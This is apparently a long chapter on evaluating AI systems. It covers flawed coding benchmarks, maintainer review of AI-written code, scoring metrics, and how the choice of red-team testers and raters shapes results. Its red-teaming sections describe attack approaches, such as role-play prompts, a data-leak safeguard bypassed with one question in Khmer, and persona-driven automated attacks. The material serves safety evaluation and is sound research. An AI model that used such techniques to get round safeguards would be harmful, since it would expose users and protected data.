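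By early 2026 the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were rising slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the tests were at fault. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a detail that a correct solution doesn't need. One test looks for a function called "get_annotation", a name the task never mentions, so a solution that uses another name fails. In another 26, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One task describes a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests cover three.

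OpenAI audited only the tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests are most likely, so the 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 tasks are all sound, 16% of the benchmark is flawed.

Unfair tests lower scores, but OpenAI also found that training data can raise them. The tasks and their solutions are public, and models have been trained on some of them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them requires a parameter called "edit_only" that the description doesn't ask for, and the model's written reasoning draws on information about the parameter from the software's release history. A model trained on the original fix can pass such a test by supplying the expected name, while a model that solves the problem independently fails.

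OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. Five engineers then reviewed each flagged task and found 249 broken tasks (34.1% of the benchmark). A parallel review by AI agents and a researcher found 200 (27.4%). Some tests let incomplete solutions pass. The best pass rate had reached 80.3%, or about 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves only 482 sound tasks, and the other review's leaves 531, so a model with that score must have passed at least 56 broken tasks, and perhaps more than 100.

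### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Even with perfect tests, code that works may be hard to read or maintain. In an open-source project, maintainers read each proposed change and decide whether to merge it, which means adding it to the project. METR (2026), a research organisation that studies AI capabilities, asked four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 AI-written changes as they would in real life. The changes came from five models, covered 95 tasks and had mostly passed the automatic tests. METR did not tell the maintainers who or what had written each one. (A smaller METR study in 2025 had used 18 tasks, one model and its own staff as reviewers.)

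The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted gets an adjusted score of 50%. Before this adjustment, acceptance was on average 35 percentage points below the pass rate on the tests. After it, the gap was 24 points, and roughly half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged.

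The size of the gap is uncertain, partly because the 68% comes from 47 changes. Given sampling error alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. At 55%, that model's adjusted score would rise from 50% to 62%, and at 81% it would fall to 42%. METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. But the gap appeared in all three projects, at 18, 23 and 43 points, so it's unlikely to be a quirk of one maintainer.

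Some of the rejections concerned style or a project's conventions, and METR thinks better instructions could prevent many of these. In other cases the code had passed every test, but the maintainers found that it didn't solve the problem or that it broke something else. The models had one attempt and no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. The study therefore shows how far a test score can overstate the usefulness of a first draft, but not what the models could achieve with a reviewer's help. Newer models may also do better.

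METR's results do not necessarily contradict OpenAI's audit. METR showed maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected an acceptable change. This is weak evidence that such errors are rare, because one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19% even in a random sample, and METR did not choose these changes at random. The two organisations also asked different questions. OpenAI asked whether a test could reject code that works, while METR asked whether the tests had rejected code that a maintainer would merge, which must also be well written. The same benchmark can easily be too strict about function names and too lenient about code quality.

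Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers created tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainers wrote criteria for an acceptable change and marked some of them as blockers. A change that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other change is scored by the weighted share of all the criteria it meets.

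In one task, the model had to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and the old method for the rest. The user would see the same text, so a test of the output would pass. This counted as a blocker under the criteria, because a later change to the function could send the two parts of the message to different places.

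Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from 55% more projects, with 43% more blockers. At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, compared with 54.6% on the previous version. The gap between the best and worst of eight models grew from 11 to 28 points, and Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third place to sixth. Because the tasks and the criteria changed together, we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from stricter standards.

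FrontierCode comes closer than SWE-bench to measuring whether a maintainer would approve a change, but maintainers don't review the models' solutions. Tests and a language model apply criteria that the maintainers wrote. Lu and colleagues say that maintainers would approve any change that meets the criteria, but they don't report a trial in which maintainers judged new solutions independently. They also claim an 81% improvement in accuracy, but the figure refers in one place to wrongly accepted solutions and in another to all grading errors. Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes these claims hard for outsiders to check.

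### How a scoring rule can change a trend

Giving zero for any failed blocker has a large effect on the score. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of clearing each blocker, independently of the others. It clears them all 60% of the time when there are ten, but only 49% of the time when there are 14, although the quality of its work hasn't changed.

The same arithmetic can make steady progress look sudden. Many benchmarks use exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if every token (a word or a piece of one) is correct. If a model gets each token right with probability p and its errors are independent, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability p^10:

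| Accuracy per token | Exact match on ten tokens |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.60 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

The rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is practically invisible under exact match, while the smaller rise from 0.90 to 0.95 adds 25 points.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) applied this argument to reports that language models acquire some abilities abruptly once they reach a certain size. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported jumps occurred under two metrics, one of which was exact match.

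Jason Wei, who helped popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied that exact match is often what people care about, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on some benchmarks stayed at chance level until training reached a certain point, even with gradual metrics. So the choice of metric explains some jumps but probably not all. The calculation above also holds only if errors are independent. If a model always got all ten tokens right or all ten wrong, exact match would equal per-token accuracy, so it would not distort the results.

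METR's study of maintainers shows how hard it can be to compare trends under two metrics. The models' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly when judged by maintainers than by the tests. But the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. METR considers this weak evidence that progress is slower by the maintainers' standard.

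Changing the unit can also make a gap look larger. METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is the time a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of about 50 minutes based on test results and about 8 minutes based on maintainers' judgments.

### When measurement corrects human judgment

Maintainers found problems that automatic tests had missed, but people can also misjudge things that are easy to measure with a clock. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran with 16 developers, who completed 246 tasks in projects where they had an average of five years' experience. METR randomly assigned whether developers could use AI on each task, so they couldn't save it for easy tasks or hard ones. When AI was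 allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

Before starting, the developers expected AI to save them 24% of their time on average. Afterwards, they believed it had saved them 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI.

The slowdown applies to a small group of experts who used early-2025 tools on code they knew very well. What matters for evaluation is that the developers still believed they had been faster after doing the work. A team that had only asked them would have got the direction of the effect wrong. (Asking them would make more sense if the construct were how pleasant or tiring the work is.)

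Measuring task time produced less clear results in a later METR study. In February 2026, METR estimated that AI had reduced task time by 18% for developers who returned from the first trial, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For newly recruited developers, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no change. METR thinks AI probably sped developers up, but that the results may leave out the people and tasks it helped most. For instance, a developer who dreads doing a task without AI may keep it out of an experiment that might forbid AI.

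Self-reported speedups have meanwhile become much larger. In METR's May 2026 survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean tasks take two-thirds less time. That is well outside the range METR had estimated for the returning developers, although the survey covered different people at a later date. Respondents reported smaller increases in the value of their work, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. Without a new trial that solves the selection problem, neither the survey nor the timings can show how much faster developers now are.

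### Checks to run on a metric

Benchmark designers often don't give readers the information they need to judge a metric. In *Measuring what Matters* (November 2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading AI conferences. Most defined what they were meant to measure, but about half of those definitions were contested, as happens with broad ideas such as reasoning. Only 16% used statistical tests to compare models. Without such a test, readers can easily mistake luck for progress. If two models score about 80% on 500 tasks, a two-point lead may well be due to chance.

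A team can run some checks before it tests any system. Lu and colleagues had each task's author write a deliberately bad solution to see whether it would pass, and a valid but unusual one to see whether it would fail. The health team could have tested its keyword rule this way in five minutes.

Once there are real outputs, the team should audit a random sample of the outputs the metric rejected and another of those it accepted. Auditing only the rejected outputs would catch the paracetamol answer but miss the false promise about kidneys. The person checking should judge each output before seeing the metric's verdict, just as OpenAI's engineers judged each task in the SWE-Bench Pro audit before looking at the automated analysis. A small sample can miss errors. If an expert checks 50 rejected answers and agrees with every rejection, the true error rate could still be about 6%.

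The results of the audit should accompany the score. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) argues that every leaderboard should disclose what reviewers found, which requirements appear only in the tests, how its makers checked for leaks and how models score on the cleaner tasks. Ganhotra notes that OpenAI published its findings about both benchmarks but not its labels for individual tasks. Without those labels, a model's score on the sound tasks can be very uncertain. Suppose a model solves 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and 82 of the 500 are flawed. It solved 96% of the sound tasks if it failed all the flawed ones, but only 76% if it passed them all.

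To find out whether a passing output is good enough to use, the team can compare the metric with expert acceptance. METR's design is a good model, especially its use of previously accepted human work. The health team could mix pharmacists' answers with the chatbots' and ask other pharmacists which they would be willing to give a patient. If the reviewers reject 30% of their colleagues' answers, a chatbot with a 30% rejection rate is doing as well as the pharmacists.

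Finally, the teams can compare the metric with later outcomes. A software team can record how often it has to repair or remove AI-written code within six months, and the health team can ask patients a week later what they took and whether they had problems. These outcomes are closer to what the teams care about, but the data take time to collect and are usually incomplete. A software team never learns how the code it rejected would have performed, and patients who became seriously ill may be the least likely to reply.

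## Choosing the people who test the system

An evaluation can only score the answers that testers get from the system. If no tester asks about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure tablets, even a well-designed metric will make chatbot A look safer than it is. Testers decide which failures to look for, and their languages and knowledge limit which ones they can find.

### What testers do when they can choose

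An early exercise at Anthropic shows how much can depend on a few people. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes 38,961 attacks on early chatbots by 324 US crowdworkers. The researchers asked the workers to make the chatbot say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and suggested some topics, but left the choice to them.

Of the 115 workers who filled in a demographic survey, 94 were white, one was Hispanic and two were 65 or older. About two-thirds had a college degree, twice the US rate. Ganguli and colleagues collected the attacks anonymously, so they couldn't match them to survey responses. The survey shows which groups were underrepresented, but not whether more workers from those groups would have found different failures.

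The differences between individuals are clearer. About 50 of the 324 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks. An average over all the attacks is therefore only as stable as one from at most 77 equally active testers, less than a quarter of the actual number. This equivalent number is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of each worker's share of the attacks. Some workers were also much better than others at getting harmful answers.

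These differences did not distort the comparison between chatbots, because Ganguli and colleagues assigned workers to chatbots at random and found the same main results after adjusting for skill and activity. But random assignment can't make up for attacks that no worker thought of. No worker asked for malicious code, although the models' training data included Python. The dataset also lacks attacks that ask a chatbot to play a malevolent character, which Anthropic's own staff had found worked well. Paying most workers a fixed sum per five conversations probably made these gaps worse. Some workers used a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another.

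*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in public reports on six exercises, two of which were Anthropic's. Crowdsourced teams with little time concentrated on risks where they could succeed easily, while subject experts explored other risks in more depth. The experts usually had more time and sometimes had access to models without safeguards, so expertise may explain only part of the difference.

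Specialists have their own habits. Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who create or reuse red-teaming datasets, all with a background in computer science. Twenty saw the job as searching a huge space of possible prompts, and the other two saw it as detecting known kinds of bad content. Nineteen worked only with single prompts, which can't reveal a chatbot that refuses at first but complies on the fifth message. Only three of the 22 worked in industry, but Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, make the related complaint that most red teamers at companies know little about linguistics, culture or law.

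### Telling testers what to attack

A team can also decide in advance what its testers should look for. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024), in *STAR*, had 225 testers hold 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot. For each conversation, a program filled in a template with up to five instructions:

- the rule that the chatbot should break
- how hard to push
- a situation to imitate, such as looking up facts
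- a topic, which the tester chose before starting
- for hate speech and stereotypes, a group to target, defined by race, gender or both

Weidinger and colleagues then compared the topics of these conversations with those in three other datasets: Anthropic's attacks, conversations from a public contest at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2023, and conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a chatbot behaved badly. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and sorted them by similarity into 20 clusters. The percentages below come from their counts for seven of these clusters.

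| Topic | Ganguli and colleagues (open) | DEF CON (open) | Weidinger and colleagues (structured) | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | <1% |
| Personal and financial data | 3% | 13% | <1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | <1% | 1% | 30% |
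| Image analysis and software | <1% | <1% | 0% | 13% |

The testers with structured instructions focused on the topics they were assigned, but they did not cover a wider range than the other testers. Their three largest clusters hold 56% of their conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic's testers and 43% for DEF CON's. Structured instructions therefore let a team control what testers examine, but the team may learn almost nothing about the topics it leaves out. Only seven of the 3,976 structured conversations fell into the cluster on personal and financial data.

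None of the three exercises looked much like the conversations that users flagged. Nearly a third of those concerned advice and recommendations, which made up about 1% or less of each exercise. (Users may flag an answer for being useless as well as harmful, so a safety team need not copy their priorities exactly.)

The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of the instructions themselves, because the exercises also used different chatbots, testers and goals, and a chatbot's writing style can affect how a program groups its conversations. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that they relied on existing datasets instead of running an experiment. A fair test would randomly assign testers from the same pool to open or structured instructions and have them all test the same chatbot.

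The better argument for structure is that it allows fair comparisons between targets. When testers choose whom to attack, one group may have a high failure rate only because the most skilled attackers chose it. Weidinger and colleagues assigned targets at random, so they could check whether the chatbot's failures about, say, Black women were the sum of its failures about Black people and about women. They were not, since a statistical model that included combinations of race and gender fitted the results significantly better for both hate speech and stereotypes. Exploratory analysis suggested that the chatbot stereotyped women of colour more readily than white men.

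### Whether belonging to the group helps

Someone who has heard a slur all their life may recognise a veiled version that others miss, and may also know how to get a system to produce one. Weidinger and colleagues tested both ideas. For attacks on a particular group, they aimed to have half come from members of that group (the in-group) and half from other people (the out-group). They normally chose raters from the attacked group too, but collected some out-group ratings for comparison.

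| Measure | In-group | Out-group | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who saw a hate speech violation | 50% | 41% | <0.01 |
| Raters who saw a stereotyping violation | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |
| Raters who saw a violation, both rules combined | 45% | 39% | 0.01 |
| Attackers who got the assigned rule broken | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attackers who got any rule broken | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups did not really differ. At the usual 0.05 threshold, in-group raters saw significantly more hate speech violations, but the difference for stereotypes was not significant. The combined out-group rate is 30% in the paper's text but 39% in its table, the figure used above. The table isn't entirely consistent either, because pooling two rates of 41% can't produce 39%, so the separate results are safer to quote.

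There are two reasons to be cautious about the gap in hate speech ratings. First, only 17% of the conversations had ratings from both groups, so some of the gap may come from differences between the conversations each group judged. Second, the significance tests treat every rating as independent, but each rater supplied almost 60 ratings on average. A few strict raters can shift a group's rate, so the p-values understate the real uncertainty.

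The raters who found more violations were also not necessarily more accurate, since there is no independent standard for which conversations broke the rule. The raters' written explanations suggest that the groups applied somewhat different criteria. In-group raters more often objected to indirect references and "positive" stereotypes, while out-group raters more often objected when the chatbot didn't challenge a user's offensive remark, and seemed more willing to accept a disclaimer as a defence. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people a remark demeans have the better claim to judge it. This moral argument for matching raters would hold even if both groups found the same number of violations.

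The results give little support for using in-group attackers. They did slightly worse at breaking the assigned rule, and the p-value implies that the true difference is probably between 9 points worse and 3 points better, so a large advantage is unlikely. For breaking any rule, the range is about 1 point worse to 13 points better, so a real benefit is possible. The detailed instructions may also have helped outsiders catch up. Success rates also don't measure whether group members found different failures, such as stereotypes that outsiders have never heard of.

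### Bringing in an arbitrator

Matched raters still disagreed a good deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50. Weidinger and colleagues had two people rate each conversation on a four-point scale from "definitely broke the rule" to "definitely didn't" and explain their ratings in writing. When the ratings were at least two steps apart, a third person from the same group read the conversation and both explanations, then added their own rating and explanation. The team kept all three ratings.

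The arbitrators usually weighed both arguments. In one dispute, a user complained about racism from white women, and the chatbot's reply included a reminder that not all white women are racist. The arbitrator agreed with one rater that the chatbot should have avoided the subject, but decided that the reply rejected a stereotype and so broke no rule.

The explanations also showed where the rules were unclear. For example, raters disagreed about whether a story that describes violence against slaves "promotes" violence. A team that reads such explanations during a pilot can clarify its criteria before the main test.

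Weidinger and colleagues did not test whether arbitration produces better verdicts. They could have sent the same disputes to a second arbitrator to see how often the two agreed. The trigger for arbitration also misses some disputes. "Probably broke the rule" and "probably didn't" are only one step apart, so two raters can reach opposite verdicts without an arbitrator seeing the case. A team that reports a yes-or-no result should send every split verdict to arbitration.

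### What testing costs the testers

Asking people to make an AI system insult their own group can hurt them. For *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) recruited 20 students and graduates of universities outside Seoul, whom many South Koreans look down on as less able. Each spent 45 minutes trying to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, produce stereotypes about people like them. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 successful, 14 ambiguous and 16 unsuccessful.

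Many of the testers' attacks came from their own experience. A private tutor had heard that parents in a competitive neighbourhood wanted only tutors from prestigious universities, so he asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a tutor from a regional university and then gossips to a friend. The chatbot added insults that he hadn't suggested, including that the tutor looked shabby. Other testers used their own discomfort as a guide and pressed further when a reply reminded them of something that had happened to them.

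Testers' distress rose sharply during the session, with an effect size of 1.08, meaning the average increase was slightly larger than the standard deviation of the changes. Negative emotions rose by a similar amount. Testers also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group's standing. One said, "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", because the chatbot had learned from what so many people write. Five reacted so strongly that the researchers recommended follow-up support.

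Yet many testers also felt proud of finding failures and believed their work could protect others. Fourteen wanted a longer session. Their personal self-esteem and positive emotions did not change significantly, although a study of 20 people could easily miss a modest change.

Kim and colleagues had no out-group testers, so their results can't show that outsiders would have found fewer or different stereotypes. The testers scored their own attacks and had templates. Someone with no experience of this prejudice could also have asked a chatbot to play a snobbish interviewer. No tester attacked a stereotype about another group, so it's unclear how much of the distress came from the personal connection and how much from reading abuse. The harm to testers might be greater in an ordinary workplace, because the researchers had excluded seven applicants whose answers to a trauma questionnaire suggested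 that they were at risk.

The crowdworkers in Ganguli and colleagues' study reported enjoying the work, but they could choose topics they felt able to handle. Structured instructions take away much of that freedom, and matching attackers to targets puts the heaviest burden on the people the abuse is about. Weidinger and colleagues found no clear gain in success from matching attackers, so a team has little reason to require people to attack their own group. It can invite volunteers instead, who may know of stereotypes missing from its list.

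Kim and colleagues told testers they could stop at any time with full pay. A researcher trained in counselling watched for signs of distress, and testers had a rest and a debriefing after each session. The study can't show which of these precautions helped. The researchers also suggest rewarding testers for recording good replies, so that they can succeed without being insulted.

### Testing across countries and languages

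A team that tests only in English can't learn how a chatbot behaves in Thai. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence organised a test of four language models in nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) reports that 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology met in Singapore, and 308 more people from seven countries took part online.

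Before the test, the experts chose the biases that mattered most in their own countries. India's experts added caste and South Korea's added physical appearance, neither of which was among the nine categories on the organisers' shared list. Testers acted as ordinary users and did not know which model they were talking to. Flattering questions, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, were effective at drawing out biased answers. A team that listed only insults would have missed these flattering stereotypes, much as the outsiders in Weidinger and colleagues' study more often overlooked positive stereotypes.

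*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) uses the Singapore exercise as a case study and argues that such public exercises supply testers who understand local norms. The choice of caste and physical appearance supports that argument, but the exercise had no comparison team of outsiders, so it can't show how many more failures the testers found because of their local knowledge.

The headline numbers are harder to interpret. Of the 1,335 successes that annotators accepted from the in-person event, 69.4% were in regional languages and the rest were in English. These are shares of the successes, not success rates, so if testers also made 69.4% of their attempts in regional languages, the models would have done equally well in both. The tasks also differed, since the English part focused on local forms of bias and the regional-language part on whether safeguards held up in that language.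 IMDA adds that the testers' language skills influenced the result. Similarly, 86.1% of successes took a single prompt, but the scoring system was designed to reward single prompts.

The two events also allow a rough comparison of tester groups. Annotators accepted 60% of the experts' 2,209 submissions and 61% of the online participants' 3,104. These rates don't show that the groups were equally skilled, because they leave out attempts that testers didn't submit. The experts averaged about 25 accepted submissions each and the online participants about six, but the experts were attending an organised event while the others logged in whenever they liked over 12 days. The averages therefore don't show that the experts were four times as productive for the same effort.

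In 2026, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to make simulated apps reveal protected data. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a participant who needed 58 techniques and more than an hour to succeed in English, but succeeded with their first question in Khmer. This is an example of a safeguard failing in another language, but it is one case, and if the participant tried English first, they may have learned from those attempts. A stronger test would have bilingual testers make the same requests in both languages, in random order, and record every attempt.

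Programs can make this kind of controlled comparison cheaply, at least with imaginary testers. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) describes an automated red teamer that writes attacks from a persona's viewpoint. In two examples, attacks written as a political strategist and as a stay-at-home mother succeeded where the program had failed without a persona. Successful attacks written without personas often relied on historical scenarios, while expert personas led to more varied strategies. Personas are useful for getting more varied prompts, but these results don't show that a real stay-at-home mother would write the same prompts or find the same failures.

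### Choosing testers for the health chatbots

The health team should use structured instructions for the dangers it already knows about. A program could combine eight medical conditions, three age groups and four languages into 96 patient profiles, and the team could ask testers to pose as each one. With 20 conversations per profile, the team needs 1,920 conversations, and its estimate for any single profile could still be off by more than 20 percentage points. If it cares mainly about differences between languages, it can pool the other categories, which gives it 480 conversations per language and a margin of error of about 4 or 5 points.

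The team should leave some sessions open, because the list will have gaps. Ganguli and colleagues also suggest combining the two approaches. People who take several medicines, care for a sick parent or speak the languages of local patients are a sensible choice for the open sessions, since they can ask questions the team wouldn't think of. The evidence that such testers widen coverage consists mostly of examples, so the team should check whether they do so in its own test. It can give every group of testers the same amount of time, then count how many distinct failures each group finds that no other group found.

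Matching raters to the people affected is a separate decision that makes the most sense for questions such as whether an answer demeans older patients. The main benefit is that these raters can notice offence that others may miss. Matching doesn't help with the ibuprofen answer, because having high blood pressure doesn't teach anyone how the drugs interact.

The team should pay testers by the hour and limit how many conversations each one contributes. Every tester should try both chatbots, in random order and without knowing which is which. Otherwise, chatbot B could look less safe only because the most inventive tester happened to test it.

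## Choosing raters from the public

To learn how safe the chatbots' answers seem to patients, the health team needs ordinary people to rate them. The easiest place to find raters is an online panel, a company's list of people who do short tasks for pay. Panels don't mirror the population, and people over 50 use them less than younger people do. Whether this matters depends on how much ratings differ between groups and on what the team wants to conclude.

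### Safety ratings by age, ethnicity and sex

Most rating exercises use three to five raters per item, which is too few to compare groups. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, collected far more ratings for each of 1,340 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A pool of 173 raters in the US and India gave 990 of these conversations 60 to 70 ratings each. In a second pool, 123 US raters from a range of age and ethnic groups each rated all of the other 350. The researchers then discarded 13 raters from the first pool and 19 from the second for careless work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings for each of the 350 conversations.

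Raters answered 16 or 24 questions about each conversation, on subjects such as harmful content, bias and misinformation, and a single "yes" marked the conversation as unsafe. This rule can turn small differences between raters into large ones, because each question is another chance to answer "yes". If the answers are independent, a rater with a 1% chance of answering "yes" to each of 16 questions about a harmless conversation will call it unsafe 15% of the time, and a rater with a 2% chance will do so 28% of the time.

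In one of the conversations, a user suggested looking for "the lynching tree", and the chatbot cheerfully replied that it would be there when the user returned. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues, 2024), an analysis of these ratings, reports that 36% of the 25 White raters called the reply unsafe, compared with 70% of the 23 Black raters. Under a majority rule, the Black raters alone would have failed the reply, but the White raters alone would not have. The researchers picked this conversation as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such reversals occur.

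To find general patterns, Homan and colleagues used multilevel models. Like the four-part sum in the first section, these estimate how unsafe each conversation is and how strict each rater is, but they also include the rater's age, sex, ethnicity and education. One version lets characteristics combine, so that the difference between men and women can vary by ethnicity. Its published coefficients imply the following chances that a typical member of each group calls a typical conversation from the first round of ratings unsafe:

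| Ethnicity | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| White | 9% | 12% |
| South Asian | 13% | 33% |
| East Asian | 9% | 3% |

Neither sex nor ethnicity had a clear effect by itself in this version. The extra effect for East Asian women is fairly certain, while the 95% interval for South Asian women barely includes zero.

Homan and colleagues overstate their findings when they conclude that ethnicity matters only in combination with other factors. In a model that includes such combinations, the coefficient for "South Asian" describes only South Asian men in the first round. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), the longer version of the paper, includes a simpler model without combinations. In that model, South Asian raters as a whole called clearly more conversations unsafe than White raters did, and East Asian raters clearly fewer. Nearly all the South Asian raters lived in India,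 so neither model can separate ethnicity from country.

Age had the clearest independent effect, with younger raters calling more conversations unsafe. For White men, the coefficients imply that the chance of calling a conversation unsafe was about 16% in Generation Z, the youngest group, and 6% in Generation X and older. (One passage in the paper states the opposite, but the coefficients, the graph and the discussion all show that younger raters were stricter.) Although the oldest group was more lenient on average, 67% of it objected to the reply about the lynching tree, compared with 55% of the youngest.

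Some of the more striking results come from very few raters. Only ten raters were Indigenous. Their chance of calling a conversation unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, while White raters' chance rose by 11 points. Homan and colleagues also report that Indigenous raters without a college education were about three times as likely as White raters to call content unsafe, but the interval for that ratio runs from 0.79 to 15.71, which includes 1, meaning no difference.

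### Differences between countries

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) examined how ratings differ by geography. The researchers recruited 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, and had each person rate how offensive 40 English social media comments were on a five-point scale. Raters in China, Brazil and Egypt used the scale significantly differently from the rest. The researchers chose comments likely to divide people, so opinions on ordinary comments probably differ less.

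For some comments, the majority verdict depended on the raters' region. One comment blamed feminism for the existence of transgender athletes and students. Majorities in North America, Latin America, Oceania and the Arab countries found it offensive, while majorities in Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian and Chinese cultural regions did not. A company that recruited all its raters in one region would have seen only one of these results.

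These reversals are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers guaranteed only three raters per region for each comment. If every rater in every region had a 50% chance of finding a comment offensive, the majorities in eight regions with three raters each would still split four to four 27% of the time. Davani and colleagues also picked this comment from 4,554 because the regions disagreed about it so much, which makes it even more likely that chance contributed to the split.

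Their agreement statistics use all the comments and are more informative. Agreement among raters from the same region was between 0.09 and 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between a region's raters and everyone else was between 0.09 and 0.11. Agreement within the region was significantly higher in six of the eight regions, so people from the same region see offensiveness slightly more alike, but they still disagree almost as much as people from different regions.

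Davani and colleagues also sorted raters into six groups by their answers to a questionnaire about moral values. Agreement was 0.18 within one group, higher than within any region, but only 0.07 within another. Raters with similar moral values can agree more than raters from the same region, but they don't always.

Raters could also answer that they did not understand a comment. Women did so 5% of the time and men 3%. The rate was 6% in North America, Oceania and Western Europe but only 2% in sub-Saharan Africa and the Chinese cultural region. This difference is surprising because the comments were in English. People who are less sure of their English may be more reluctant to admit confusion. Like most researchers, Davani and colleagues dropped these answers, which removes a slightly larger share of some groups' ratings. A team that does the same should report how many answers it dropped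 from each group.

### When a different pool picks a different winner

Groups can differ in strictness and still agree on which system is best. To test whether they do agree, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the US and UK compare 28 language models for a project called HUMAINE. Each participant chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models side by side. After at least three messages, the participant compared the models on four qualities, including reasoning and communication style, and then overall, each time picking the better model or declaring a tie.

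The researchers recruited participants for 22 groups, or strata. Six were based on age and country, eight on ethnicity and country, and eight on political affiliation and country. Their statistical model gives each language model a skill score and adjusts it for the participant's age, ethnicity and politics. Let η be the resulting advantage of model A over model B for one participant, and let ν be the general tendency to declare ties on a question. Then:

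chance that A wins = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

chance of a tie = ν / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

The adjustments produce a separate ranking for each group. To get a ranking for the whole population, Petrova and colleagues averaged the adjustments, weighting each group by its share in the census.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. The ranking depended most on age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 places for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age. Among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, and Gemini led in both countries. An American company with mostly young customers would therefore choose a different model from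 a company that serves all ages.

Average changes in rank can exaggerate how much groups disagree. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a trivial difference in score could move a model several places. Each stratum also had only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or about 130 to 190 per model. At that size, a model's raw win rate has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The statistical model reduces this noise by using the other groups' answers. The strata were similar in size, so chance probably doesn't explain why age mattered about twice as much as ethnicity or politics. But some of the average 2.8-place change across age groups would appear even if they all had the same preferences.

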